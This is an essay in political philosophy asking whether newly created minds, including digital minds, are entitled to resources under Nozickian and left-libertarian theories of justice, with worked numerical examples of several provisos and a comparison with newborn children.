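# Entitlement theories of justice and the claims of newly created minds

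## From equal moral status to equal shares, and the entitlement reply

On an entitlement theory of justice, a person's wealth is just if she acquired it in the right way, regardless of how much other people have. She may have taken something nobody owned, received something its owner chose to sell or give her, or recovered something a thief took from her. The best-known version is in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002). He took much of it from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people come to own parts of nature by working on them.

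Philosophers have begun to ask about digital minds, which are minds that run on computer hardware and matter morally for their own sake. Whether any exist yet is an open question. If people do create such minds, and if those minds have the same moral standing as human beings, they will arrive in a world whose land, factories and computers already have owners. The question is then whether they are entitled to a share. Entitlement theorists answer that newcomers have no claim to property that others acquired justly.

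### The argument from status to shares

The case for a share goes as follows. ("New mind" covers digital minds and any other newly arrived person. A being has moral status if it or its interests matter for its own sake.)

1. A new mind whose mental life is like a human being's has the same moral status as a human being.
2. Beings with equal moral status have equal claims on resources.
3. Where people's holdings do not match those claims, the state should redistribute until they do.
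4. New minds may be very numerous.
5. So the share of each existing human being shrinks, possibly to very little.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) provide most of the material for this argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, but they do not recommend that anyone act on it. They think a naive attempt to honour the claims of digital minds could be disastrous for humanity.

Step 1 rests on two principles of non-discrimination from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both apply to beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience. Under substrate non-discrimination, two such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same status even if one grew in a womb and the other was created in a data centre. So a faithful emulation of a human brain has the same moral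 status as the original if it has the same experiences.

The principles apply only to close duplicates, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that some digital minds may differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) also note two theories of moral status that might allow exceptions to the principles. Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and human babies. Shelly Kagan holds that status can depend on what a being might easily have been. Still, step 1 looks sound for minds much like ours, and the entitlement reply does not depend on denying it.

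Step 2 is much shakier. Bostrom and Shulman themselves deny that equal status requires equal treatment in every respect. A doctor may give a scarce treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more from it. Parents owe their own children things that they do not owe to other people's. To get from status to shares, the argument needs a theory of justice that makes the link, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* describes two that could. For John Rawls, income and wealth should be equal unless an unequal distribution is to everyone's advantage. Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who wash up with no belongings on an uninhabited island, receive equal numbers of tokens, and bid for the island's resources. Put some digital minds among the survivors and they bid with as many tokens as anyone else. (Conveniently for the egalitarian, Dworkin's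 island has no owners when the survivors land.)

Step 3 is a further claim, because a person can owe something without anyone else having the right to make her hand it over. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, gives the example of a duty to attend one's mother's birthday party, which the mother may have no right to enforce even if she has every right to expect it. *The Right to Be Rich or Poor*, a review of Nozick's book, remarked that political philosophers had tended to take coercive redistribution towards equality for granted, and that after Nozick they would have to argue for it.

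Given enough hardware, people can copy a digital mind quickly and exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as a human population would in centuries. If H human beings and M new minds divide a total stock of resources R equally, each receives R/(H + M), and the human beings together keep H/(H + M) of the total. With 99 new minds for every human being, the human beings together keep one per cent.

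Whether the humans end up poor also depends on R, which may grow too. Shulman and Bostrom consider a policy that leaves humans 0.01 per cent of all resources. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it might be 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the total astronomically larger. But that policy fixes the human fraction in advance, whereas under equal division the fraction keeps falling for as long as M rises.

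### Nozick's theory of holdings

Shulman and Bostrom expect resistance from deontological theories, which treat some acts as wrong even when they would do more good than harm. On these theories, giving away one's own possessions is often admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's possessions is often impermissible. Nozick's version of this view covers possessions most fully.

Nozick (1974), in the chapter *Distributive Justice*, divides the subject into three topics. Justice in acquisition concerns how an unowned thing first becomes someone's property. Justice in transfer concerns how holdings pass from one person to another, by sale or gift and without force or fraud. Rectification concerns how to correct holdings that came from a breach of the first two principles, such as theft or conquest. In a world with no past wrongs, the first two principles would be enough. A person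 would be entitled to a thing if and only if she had justly taken it from nature or justly received it from somebody entitled to it. To check a title, one traces the chain of owners back to the first.

Nozick never states the principles in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* considers this a serious problem because he also never explains why acts of these kinds can create a title.

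What he does argue for is the general shape of the theory. It is a historical theory, one on which a distribution is just because of how it came about. On a patterned theory, a distribution is just when it fits a rule such as equality or need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with three distributions of income among three people:

| Distribution | A | B | C | Total | How it came about |
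| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 | B and C exploit A, much like a slave, for one week a month |
| D2 | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 | B owns A as a slave and employs C as overseer |
| D3 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 | A is free |

Someone who wants the largest total picks D2. An egalitarian picks D1. Rawls's difference principle, which requires inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the worst off, also favors D1, because the poorest person gets 9 there and 8 in D3. None of these rules selects D3, the only distribution in which A is free. The example is a little unfair to Rawls, whose theory gives priority to a principle of equal basic liberties that would rule out slavery whatever the incomes. But it does show that a table of incomes leaves out facts that matter to justice.

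Nozick's most famous argument against patterns concerns the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain. It starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks just, which we can suppose is equality. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each ticket. A million people come to see him over the season, so he ends it $250,000 richer and the distribution is no longer equal. Yet the fans were entitled to their money under the original distribution, and each chose to spend some of it this way, so Nozick asks how the result could be unjust. If the state takes the money back to restore equality, people will soon upset the pattern again by buying other things. Nozick concluded that nobody can maintain a pattern without continually interfering in people's lives.

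There are good replies to this. Rawls answered that people know the rules of a just tax system beforehand, so Chamberlain earns his money knowing that some of it will be taxed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that the rules would have to keep changing as the economy changed, which would bring back the unpredictable interference. An egalitarian can also aim for equality over whole lifetimes rather than at the end of each season, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s “Wilt Chamberlain” Argument for Libertarianism* (2024) points out.

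Vallentyne's objection seems to me-free readers of Nozick the hardest to shake off, because it accepts everything about the voluntary exchange.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Vallentyne's objection is the hardest to shake off, because it accepts everything about the voluntary exchange."]

People can transfer only the rights they have. Suppose everyone holds wealth on the condition that anything above 150 per cent of the average belongs to the king. If a million fans freely give Chamberlain their quarters, every transfer is valid, but his surplus still goes to the king. Nozick's Chamberlain example therefore supports his conclusion only if the fans owned their money unconditionally to begin with, which is the point in dispute.

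The Chamberlain example has another gap when applied to new minds. Everyone in it is present at the start and has a just share before the season opens, so Nozick can ask how a deal between two people could give a claim to a third party who had no claim on their holdings before. A mind created after the season never had an opening share to spend, and its complaint is not about the ticket sales. Vallentyne similarly notes that the example involves only market exchange and is compatible with heavy taxes on gifts to equalise the starting positions of people born later. A defender of existing owners therefore also needs the claim that the first owners' titles bind people who did not yet exist.

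### Equal rights without equal holdings

The entitlement theorist can accept step 1 without accepting step 2. She agrees that the new mind is an equal, and takes this to mean that it has equal rights. Those rights concern what others may do to it and don't determine how much it has.

Self-ownership, a person's full rights of control over her own body, labour and powers, is central to the entitlement reply. A self-owner owes no one a service she has not agreed to provide. Nozick grounds such rights in the fact that people lead separate lives, so that no one may be sacrificed for the benefit of others. He also ties them to the capacities for reason, free will, moral agency and shaping a life according to some overall conception of it. None of these capacities requires a biological body, so a digital mind that had them would own itself. Nobody could use it without its consent, and it could work,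 trade and take unowned things on the same terms as anyone else, subject to the Lockean proviso, the condition that acquiring or using a resource must leave enough for others.

Vallentyne points out a limit to this generosity. Nozick assumes that rights protect choices and never argues against the alternative view that they can protect interests. His theory would therefore give little protection to a digital mind that could suffer but could not run its own life.

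Nozick also argues, against step 3, that seizing the results of someone's labour is equivalent to seizing hours from him, and makes those who do it part-owners of him. If the state taxed a nurse's wages to bring each new mind up to an equal share, the new minds would in effect have a claim on part of her working life. This argument has some force for wages, but much less for the value of land or minerals in their natural state, which nobody's labour produced. Libertarians disagree about these resources. Right-libertarians hold that people own themselves and may take unowned resources subject to a weak proviso or none. Left-libertarians agree about self-ownership, but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Shulman and Bostrom make a related point against relying on property rights for protection: even if nobody violates a right, new minds might still have stronger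 claims than human beings to state aid and natural resources.

In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between general and special rights, which helps to locate the disagreement. A person has a general right, such as freedom of speech, simply as a person and against everyone. A special right arises from a particular transaction or relationship, as when a promise gives one person a right against another. Hart's thesis, as quoted in course notes from Pomona College, was that if there are any moral rights, there is at least one natural right, the equal right of everyone to be free.

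In Hart's terms, a new mind has all the general rights but has not yet earned or contracted for any special rights. Vallentyne finds the same structure in Nozick, once we add a principle that Nozick left unstated: people start life with rights over themselves, and get rights over external things only through what they or others do. The argument for equal shares needs a general right to holdings, which Nozick's theory does not include.

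Property fits Hart's scheme awkwardly, though. If Ann promises Ben a field, only Ann takes on a duty. If Ann fences a field that nobody owns, everyone acquires a duty to keep off it, including people born a century later who never agreed to it. Her title arises from a past act, like a special right, but binds everyone, like a general right. Before she put up the fence, anyone could walk across the field. Vallentyne thinks it implausible that she can always take that liberty away when the loss leaves others worse off. This seems the right point for a new mind to make its claim, which need not appeal to equality of wealth.

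### Three results and the parity test

Applied to a particular newcomer, the entitlement reply can have three results. It may defeat the claim, so that nobody has an enforceable duty to give the newcomer anything, though anyone may still give to charity. It may limit the claim to less than an equal share, for instance to whatever keeps the newcomer from being worse off than if resources had stayed unowned. Or the claim may hold only against someone in particular, such as the newcomer's creator or the holder of stolen property. A householder who is neither then owes nothing, at least while the person responsible is solvent.

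Shulman and Bostrom propose checking such verdicts by asking whether people could endorse the same arrangement for humans or other non-digital minds in analogous circumstances. This parity test catches arguments that prove too much, meaning that if they worked, they would also establish something we have good reason to reject.

The crudest version of the entitlement reply is that a newly created mind has no claim on anything because everything already had an owner when it arrived. The same argument applies to a baby born this morning to parents who own nothing, since the premise concerns only who owned what and when. Anyone who thinks that somebody has an enforceable duty to feed the baby must therefore conclude that the crude version is false or lacks a premise. Its defender can accept the result for the baby as well, or can look for a relevant difference between the baby and the created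 mind. She cannot simply point out that the baby is human, unless she is willing to give up step 1.

The test is also a problem for egalitarians. Babies are born with full moral status, but states do not give each of them an equal share of the national wealth. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states also spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners of the same moral status, a practice to which cosmopolitan critics object. Either such practices wrong a great many human beings, or equal moral status does not by itself entitle someone to an equal share.

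The result of the parity test depends heavily on what counts as the same position. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could make any number of exact copies of themselves. They expect that such a society would change its constitution, perhaps by making each person share her voting power with her copies, so that no one could win elections by copying herself. A similar rule for digital minds could pass the test because we would impose it on humans with the same power to multiply, but a rule that denied digital minds the vote merely because they run on computers would fail.

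## A newcomer in a world where everything is owned

In the second edition of his essay on population, published in 1803, the English economist Thomas Malthus considered a man born into a world that other people already possess. If the man's parents cannot feed him and nobody wants his labour, Malthus wrote, he has "no claim of right to the smallest portion of food". Malthus left this passage out of later editions, as Collins notes in *Malthus and the feast*, but it is still about the bluntest statement of the view that latecomers can claim nothing.

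Malthus allowed the man a just demand on his parents. To see what a newcomer can claim from everyone else, suppose that natural forces bring an adult into existence, with no parents or maker, in a world where every field, mine, river and computer already has an owner. (This is a simplification, since nobody owns the asteroids.) If somebody had deliberately created her, that person might have to provide for her first. Since nobody did, she can make claims only on the owners in general.

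### From Locke's condition to Nozick's

Locke, in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), was more generous than Malthus. He argued that a person who works on something unowned comes to own it, at least where he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. He began the same chapter by claiming that people have a right to their preservation, and so to meat and drink, once they are born, however late that is.

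Locke's condition, the original Lockean proviso, is very hard to satisfy on a finite planet if taken literally. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick set out an argument that nobody could ever have satisfied it. Suppose Z is the first person to find no good land left to claim. Y took the last of it and so broke the proviso, which means Y's claim fails. But then X, who claimed land just before Y, had left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X's claim fails too. The same step applies to W, and so on back to A, the first person to claim land. If the argument worked, the existence of one person with no good land left to claim would mean that nobody had ever rightfully owned land.

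Nozick blocked the argument by distinguishing two losses. Z loses the chance to make a field her own, and she may also lose the use of something she was free to use before, such as a path or a spring. Nozick counted only the second loss. If Y fences the last good field but leaves Z enough open country to walk and gather in, he has done her no wrong, and the argument no longer extends back to X.

In a fully owned world, however, the newcomer has no unowned land to use. Nozick therefore had to add that losing the use of a thing matters only if it leaves a person worse off overall. If someone takes a grain of sand from Coney Island, everybody else loses the liberty to use that grain, but nobody is worse off. The same could be true of all the land in the world, if the owners' use of it benefited other people enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick judged whether people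 were worse off by their welfare, so higher living standards can make up for having no land.

The test compares two quantities. One is the newcomer's welfare in the world as it is, W(owned). The other is her welfare if the land and resources had no owners, W(unowned), which is the baseline. The owners satisfy the proviso towards her if

W(owned) ≥ W(unowned).

Suppose the newcomer could live at a level of 10 as a forager in the unowned world. If she finds a job in the owned world and lives at 40, she has no complaint, even if the owners live at 4,000. If she can reach only 6, the owners must make up the missing 4.

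Nozick thought that owners would nearly always satisfy the Lockean proviso, which forbids acquiring property in a way that leaves others worse off. He argued that private property puts resources in the hands of people who can use them efficiently, lets inventors try out ideas without persuading a committee, and gives unpopular people more than one possible employer. He also thought that it protects people who do not exist yet, because some owners hold resources back to sell in future markets. He used these benefits to rebut the complaint that the first owners made everyone else worse off, not as the justification for property.

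The rebuttal works for a particular newcomer only if she can get at the benefits. The French socialist Charles Fourier argued that society owed everyone a guaranteed minimum, because civilisation had taken away the liberty to gather, pasture and hunt. Nozick replied that this went too far, since compensation is due only to people for whom civilisation is a net loss. Malthus's man seems to be one of them. Nobody will hire him, so he cannot buy food, and he may not gather it because the woods have owners. If he could have fed himself in an unowned forest, Nozick has to say that the owners owe him something.

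### The last water hole

An owner can satisfy the proviso for years and then fall foul of it without doing anything. Nozick imagined a desert with several water holes. All but one dry up, through no fault of the man who owns the last. From then on he may not charge whatever he likes for water. Similarly, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway off it as a trespasser. Nozick's phrase for this was that every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso. (He added in a footnote that the situation would be different if the last water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions.)

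Nozick held that the islander never had a right to exclude the castaway, because the rights that people can acquire over islands do not extend that far. He denied that these cases are emergencies in which one person's need overrides another's property rights.

The newcomer is in much the same position as the castaway, except that every island has an owner. For Nozick, the first owners' titles bind people born later, but they come with a condition, the proviso, that protects those people. It isn't enough that there was plenty of land for everyone alive when it was first claimed. Vallentyne thinks Nozick was exactly right about this, and that commentators often mistake the proviso for a test that owners face only once.

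A practical difficulty is that no single owner shuts the newcomer out. If a thousand people each own a thousandth of the land, each can truthfully tell her that there are 999 other places to try. Nozick's wording covers this case, since he forbade owners to push anyone below the baseline, whether they act together or independently. But it does not settle how the owners should divide the duty among themselves.

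Nozick also limited the proviso to things that people would have had if no one had taken them. He imagined a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and will sell it only on his own terms. People who die without the drug are no worse off than if he had never made it, and they can get the same chemicals he used. So he may keep the whole supply, although the owner of the last water hole may not. This distinction matters a great deal for a newcomer who needs a computer to exist.

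### Cohen's objection to the baseline

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Nozick's test is far too easy to pass. In his example, A and B both live off land that nobody owns. A then takes all of it and offers B a wage to work there under his direction. A organises the work well, so output rises. B gets slightly more than before, and A gets a lot more.

With numbers added, the example might look like this:

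| Arrangement | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The land stays unowned | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A takes the land and hires B | 20 | 11 | 31 |
| B takes the land and hires A | 11 | 20 | 31 |

A satisfies the proviso, because B has 11 rather than 10. But if B is as good an organiser as A, B would have had 20 by moving first. The proviso would still be satisfied even if A had no talent for organising, took the land, let B work out how to farm it better, and kept most of the gain from B's idea.

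Cohen objected that Nozick picked one comparison out of several without justifying the choice. Nozick compared A's ownership with no ownership. He could also have compared it with B's ownership, or with joint ownership, where neither may fence the land without the other's consent. B may be far worse off under A's ownership than under either of those. Cohen also objected that the test measures only B's welfare, when B has lost his independence too. B used to work as he pleased and now takes orders, and it is odd for a libertarian to ignore that loss.

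Only part of the objection applies to the newcomer. She cannot complain that she might have taken the land herself, because she did not exist when the first owners took it. The comparison with joint ownership and the point about taking orders still apply.

A libertarian can answer that the baseline is not arbitrary, because it measures what A's act did to B. Before A built the fence, B was free to use the land but had no right to keep A off it. The fence took away that freedom, but not a share in the land, since B never had one. B did lose the chance to fence the land first, but A would have lost the same chance if B had been quicker, and if that loss counted, the argument from Z back to A would apply again.

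This answer assumes that the land originally belonged to nobody rather than to everybody. Nozick pointed out that believers in collective property need a theory of acquisition as much as he does, because they must explain how the people living in an area came to have rights over it that outsiders lack. Tideman and Vallentyne (2001), in *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice*, add that if everyone jointly owned everything and had to approve each use, nobody could eat an apple or stand in a given spot without permission. The newcomer and existing humans could then veto each other's use of anything, including the air they breathe.

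It does not follow that the first owner may keep nearly all the gain. Tideman and Vallentyne agree with Nozick that just appropriation must leave people no worse off than in an unowned world, but deny that this is sufficient. A world without exclusive rights over resources would be very poor, so owners can meet Nozick's test by paying out little or nothing. An owner who defends his ownership on grounds of efficiency can claim at most what it adds over the next most efficient arrangement. Suppose A's ownership of the land produces 31, while A and B could farm it under other rules that produced 30, split equally. On grounds of efficiency, A could then claim only the extra 1, not the 11 that the two gain over the unowned world. This version of Cohen's objection avoids the worries about joint ownership, since it gives no one a veto.

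### Mack's proviso on use

Another libertarian answer does not compare owned and unowned worlds. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) recount a case from the libertarian philosopher Eric Mack. People form a ring around a woman and stand still. They do not touch her or claim to own the ground, but she can't leave without pushing through their bodies, which they own. If they are entitled to stand there, she must stay, perhaps until she starves.

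Mack concluded that self-owners need protection against more than assault. His proviso forbids people to act in ways that severely disable somebody else's "world interactive powers", roughly her ability to use her body and mind on the things around her. It applies to how people use things, whether or not they own them. Vallentyne reports that Mack rejects any special proviso on appropriation, so on Mack's view the newcomer can complain about how the owners use their land now, but not about how they got it. If every owner refuses her a place to stand, together they close her in and severely disable those powers.

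This is probably the best reply a libertarian can make to Cohen. It relies on self-ownership, which libertarians already accept, and doesn't require guessing how the newcomer would have lived in a wilderness. It also gives her a claim at once, without a dispute over who else might have taken the land. But it gives her fairly little. She gets enough access to the world to use her powers, and B in Cohen's example, who has a job and somewhere to live, gets nothing beyond his wage. The word "severely" is also vague. A newcomer who may walk on the roads but not sleep anywhere has lost some of her powers, and the rough statement of the rule doesn't settle whether that loss is severe.

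Steiner and Vallentyne accept that libertarians need a proviso on use, although they reject Mack's version. Their example is someone who destroys natural resources on a massive scale without owning any. A proviso that applied only to appropriation would not restrict him.

### Three rules for later arrivals

Steiner and Vallentyne compare three positions on what the first users of unowned resources must leave.

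Radical right-libertarians impose no proviso. They hold that whoever first claims a thing, or works on it, owns it, regardless of how other people fare. Vallentyne cites Jan Narveson and Murray Rothbard as holding this view. It implies that Malthus was right about the newcomer, at least as far as justice goes. Steiner and Vallentyne find the view implausible because one person could, without injustice, destroy the world before anyone else had claimed part of it, or take all of it and leave everyone else in misery.

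Under the *decent share* rule, a person may use or take an unowned resource if doing so either leaves her with no more than a decent lifetime opportunity to use natural resources or does not set back anyone who has less than a decent opportunity. "Decent" might mean enough for basic needs, or only enough for a life worth living. This rule doesn't require guessing what an unowned world would be like, so it avoids Cohen's complaint about the baseline. It also fits Locke's remark that people have a right to their preservation once they are born. Steiner and Vallentyne accept the rule as a minimum, at least if the threshold is low, but they do not think it is enough. If the earth could give everybody a wonderful life, and one person ruins most of it but leaves the rest of us with decent lives, he has used more than his share.

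They prefer an *equal share* rule, under which a person may use or take a resource only if this does not set back anyone who has less than an equally valuable opportunity. They argue that no human made the natural resources, so everyone has some kind of equal claim to them. People may still take more than an equal part, but they must compensate the others, for instance by leaving improved land or factories that they can use.

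Steiner and Vallentyne consider what happens when new people arrive while the first are still alive. If natural resources are worth V and m people join the first n, each person's fair share falls from V/n to V/(n + m). Suppose V is 90 units and n is 10. Each of the ten may take 9 units, provided they don't degrade them. If 20 more people then arrive, the fair share falls to 90/30, or 3 units. Each of the first ten must now give up 6 units or pay compensation for them, and those 60 units provide 3 for each newcomer.

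Vallentyne suggests that owners could keep the excess land and pay its competitive value, perhaps as a regular rent. The newcomer would then live partly on that rent.

This is much less drastic than dividing everything equally. Suppose that the ten first-comers have also built houses and machines worth 810 units, which brings their total wealth to 900. On the narrow version of the rule, which covers only natural resources and things that their owners have abandoned, the first-comers keep the 810 and a third of the 90, for a total of 840, or 93 per cent of their wealth. If the thirty people divided all 900 units equally, the first ten would keep only 300. The size of this difference depends on how much of the world's wealth comes from unimproved nature. Nozick suggested estimating that amount from the rent of unimproved land and the price of raw materials in the ground, to see how much the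 choice of proviso matters.

Steiner and Vallentyne assume that everyone in this example comes into existence as a fully formed agent, with no childhood. They also assume, initially, that nobody chose to create these people. These assumptions are unrealistic for human beings, but they fit the newcomer exactly. They also make the example easier for a libertarian to accept. If rights protect only choices, it is doubtful whether anyone can wrong people who do not exist yet. The newcomers in the example, however, can make choices as soon as they arrive, and the owners are still there to respect their rights.

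The example also divides the units among individuals, not groups. Axel Gosseries tentatively suggested that each generation might use an equal portion. With two generations, the ten first-comers could keep 45 of the 90 units however many people came after them. If human beings and digital minds were treated as two such groups, humanity could keep half of nature permanently. Steiner and Vallentyne reply that justice is a relation between individuals, and it is hard to see how one of the twenty newcomers could deserve half as much as one of the ten first-comers just because she arrived in a larger group.

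A libertarian can resist the premise behind the equal share rule. The left-libertarian Michael Otsuka argued that it would be unfair if the first person to find a resource could take it and leave later arrivals worse off than if they had found it first. Spafford (2023), in *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements*, relays Mathias Risse's reply that libertarians who oppose equality might deny that fairness bears on whether a holding is just. That position is consistent, but its holder still has to explain why a castaway may stay on the island, if not because it would be unfair to turn her away. Nozick's explanation supports only the weaker proviso.

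### Duties without consent

The newcomer never agreed to keep off anybody's land. In the book that includes that chapter, *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, Spafford argues that libertarians cannot consistently say she has a duty to do so. Many of them think that a state has authority over a person only if she has consented to it. But an owner also has authority over other people, since he decides what they may do on his land. If authority requires consent, then so does ownership. Since no one has ever consented to the appropriation of natural resources, Spafford concludes that nobody owns them.

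Spafford's second argument starts from the proviso. He points out that the moral fact of ownership does not cause anything. When someone announces that a field is his, people behave the same way whether or not his claim is morally valid, because they respond to laws, fences and beliefs. To test the claim, we should therefore ask how people would fare if everyone fully complied with the duties it creates. Spafford thinks any claim over natural resources would fail this test by leaving others worse off. His point about causes also threatens Nozick's appeal to living standards. If people would have set up legal property, with all its economic effects, even though no title was morally valid, then the prosperity does not result from the moral validity of titles.

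Tideman and Vallentyne, writing about joint ownership more than twenty years before Spafford's book, give two reasons not to require consent. Getting everyone's agreement is almost always impossible or too expensive, and it is unclear why anyone needs it if he pays proper compensation for what he takes. The appeal to impossibility is weak against Spafford, because libertarians who accept the consent theory do not conclude that a state may do without its citizens' agreement, even though getting every citizen to agree is also impossible.

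The appeal to compensation is stronger, and it is supported by the further reply that consent cannot be necessary for every duty. By arriving, the newcomer places eight billion people under a duty not to hit her, without asking any of them. Spafford agrees that she owns herself, but says that owning a field is different because claiming one's own body always satisfies the proviso and claiming land never does. On that view, though, the duties that come with a field are objectionable because they leave people worse off, not simply because nobody agreed to them. An owner who pays the newcomer enough to make up for her exclusion has largely answered that objection.

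Spafford rejects a world with no claims over resources, where a scavenger could carry off a farmer's whole crop and owe him nothing. He proposes instead that people have claims to an equal distribution, except where someone's own choice justifies her being worse off. A newcomer has not made any choices yet, so on his view she would start with a claim to an equal share.

### What a digital newcomer would get

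The newcomer could be a digital mind that nobody made, which starts running on a machine in someone's data centre. If the theory has no proviso, this mind has no claim to electricity or hardware, and the machine's owner need not keep it running.

A digital mind may not do any better under Nozick's proviso. If nobody had ever owned land or resources, there would probably be no computers and the mind could not have existed, whereas the castaway could still have stood on the island. The mind's baseline is therefore zero or undefined, and the owners cannot push it below that. Nozick's example of the medical researcher supports the same conclusion, because a computer, like the researcher's drug, is something that people would not have had anyway.

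That conclusion depends on which unowned world we choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Nozick never carefully specified his baseline. He might have meant a world in which natural resources had always stayed in common. Or he might have meant one in which all of them, or even everything people now own, returned to common use today. If everything people now own did so, a digital mind would have idle servers to use, and it could claim a right to be no worse off than it would be in that world.

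The parity test counts against the historical baseline. A woman with type 1 diabetes could not have survived long in the wilderness, where she would have had no insulin. By the reasoning above, someone who owned all the insulin and refused to sell her any would not make her worse off than her baseline. A few libertarians will accept this conclusion, but anyone who doesn't needs a different reason for rejecting the digital mind's claim.

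Mack's proviso may help a digital mind more. If the owner of its machine switches the machine off and no other owner will run the mind, it loses all its powers to interact with the world. But the woman in Mack's case could walk before others surrounded her, while the digital mind has never had any powers apart from somebody's hardware. Mack's case therefore doesn't settle whether the owners would be disabling the mind or just declining to help it.

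The decent share and equal share rules do not run into this problem, since they compare the newcomer with a threshold or with other people. What they give depends on how cheaply a digital mind can live. Take the 90 units and the ten human first-comers again, and let the 20 newcomers be digital. Suppose that a decent human life takes 2 units and a decent digital life takes 0.2, and that a digital mind in general gets as much wellbeing from 1 unit as a human being gets from 10. (The figures are invented. Running costs could turn out to be higher or lower.)

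Vallentyne also describes two equal share rules. Some left-libertarians want shares of equal value, and others want shares that give everyone an equally valuable opportunity for wellbeing, which means larger shares for people whose opportunities are otherwise limited. In this example, those people are the humans. If each human gets h units, each digital mind needs only h/10, so 10h + 20(h/10) = 90 and h is 7.5.

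| Rule | Each digital newcomer | Each human first-comer |
|---|---|---|
| No proviso | 0 | 9 |
| Nozick's proviso, historical baseline | 0 | 9 |
| Decent share | 0.2 | 8.6 |
| Equal opportunity for wellbeing | 0.75 | 7.5 |
| Equal share by value | 3 | 3 |

Giving all 20 digital minds a decent share takes 4 units in total from the humans, so giving them nothing is hard to defend. Equal shares by value take 60 units and leave each digital mind with fifteen times what it needs for a decent life.

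The gap between these rules grows as more newcomers arrive. With 36 of them, an equal share by value is 90/46, or just under 2 units. A human living on only that would have too little for a decent life, while each digital mind would have nearly ten times what it needed. If everyone took only a decent share, the same 90 units would be enough for the ten humans and 350 digital minds.

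## A newborn child and who owes it a share

Most newcomers are babies, who have parents and cannot look after themselves. *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View* (Magnusson 2018) cites a 2015 estimate that raising a child to the age of 21 in the United Kingdom cost £229,251, or about 29 per cent of a typical two-parent family's income and more than 54 per cent of a single parent's. Newborns cannot pay for this themselves, so a theory that gives newcomers no claim on other people's property has to explain who owes children this support, and why.

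### Locke on what parents owe

Locke discussed children in the first of his two treatises, where he attacked Robert Filmer's view that kings inherit their authority from Adam. Filmer held that God had given Adam the whole world as his private property, which would make Adam's children the first people to arrive in a fully owned world. Locke answered that Adam's property rested only on his right to use plants and animals to stay alive. Adam's children had the same right for the same reason, even during his lifetime.

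Locke also gave children a claim on their own parents. Children are born weak and cannot provide for themselves, so their parents must feed and maintain them. The duty goes beyond bare subsistence to the comforts of life, "as far as the conditions of their parents can afford it". He treated this as a limit on ownership: people do not own things merely for themselves, and their children have a title to part of what they own. A father who drinks away his wages while his children go hungry is therefore spending something that partly belongs to them. (Locke thought that the same title explains why children inherit.)

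The child's title covers nourishment, education and support. It gives the child no power over anyone else, and siblings hold it equally. The child does not incur an ordinary debt by receiving these things. Locke thought a man meets his obligation to his parents mainly by raising his own children, though he owes his parents something back if they fall into need.

So a child who has never worked or traded can have a property right, which is surprising in a writer famous for basing property on labour. How much the child gets depends on its parents, though. A rich man's child can claim comforts that a poor man's child cannot, and a child whose parents own nothing gets nothing from this right.

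### What Nozick left out

Nozick wrote much less about parents' duties. Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick’s Entitlement Theory*, discusses his few remarks on children. He wrote that parents may not harm their children, because "An existing person has claims". He also mentioned, without defending it, the idea that something in children's nature prevents their parents from owning them. (Susan Moller Okin argued that his theory in fact makes infants their mothers' property, and the maker of a digital mind could try the same argument.)

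Neither a ban on harm nor Nozick's three principles require anyone to feed a baby. The baby has not acquired anything, nobody has transferred anything to it, and nobody has stolen anything from it. Libertarians do not usually say that a stranger who walks past a hungry baby has harmed it, so if Nozick counted the parents' neglect as harm, he would need a reason to treat them differently. The obvious reason is that they created the baby in a condition in which it could not survive alone. This would suit a historical theory well because it concerns what the parents did, but it would be an addition to Nozick's theory.

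Andersson finds another gap in Nozick's theory, which ties rights to capacities that young children lack, such as planning a life. To her, it seems ad hoc to grant children rights anyway without explaining how they qualify. She proposes that infants are entitled to own themselves because they are potential moral subjects. Michael Tooley had doubted that anyone could define potential in a way that was precise, not arbitrary, and true of a normal human foetus. Digital minds make the problem harder, because a stored file that would become a thinking person if somebody ran it also has potential in some sense. Yet it is far from obvious that deleting the file would violate anyone's rights.

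### Whether a baby can have rights

Philosophers disagree about what rights are for. On the *choice-protecting* conception, rights protect the capacity to make choices, so only beings with a fairly robust capacity for choice have rights. On the *interest-protecting* conception, rights protect interests, so children and many animals have them too. Steiner and Vallentyne report that libertarians have historically relied on the choice-protecting conception. Libertarians have also usually required that a being already be able to choose, so on their view a month-old baby has no rights.

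A digital mind, however, might start up with the abilities of a competent adult. Locke thought Adam began life this way, with full strength and reason, while all his descendants are born infants. On the choice-protecting conception, such a mind would have full rights from its first second, while a newborn baby would have none. Most people would rank the baby's claims at least as high as the digital mind's.

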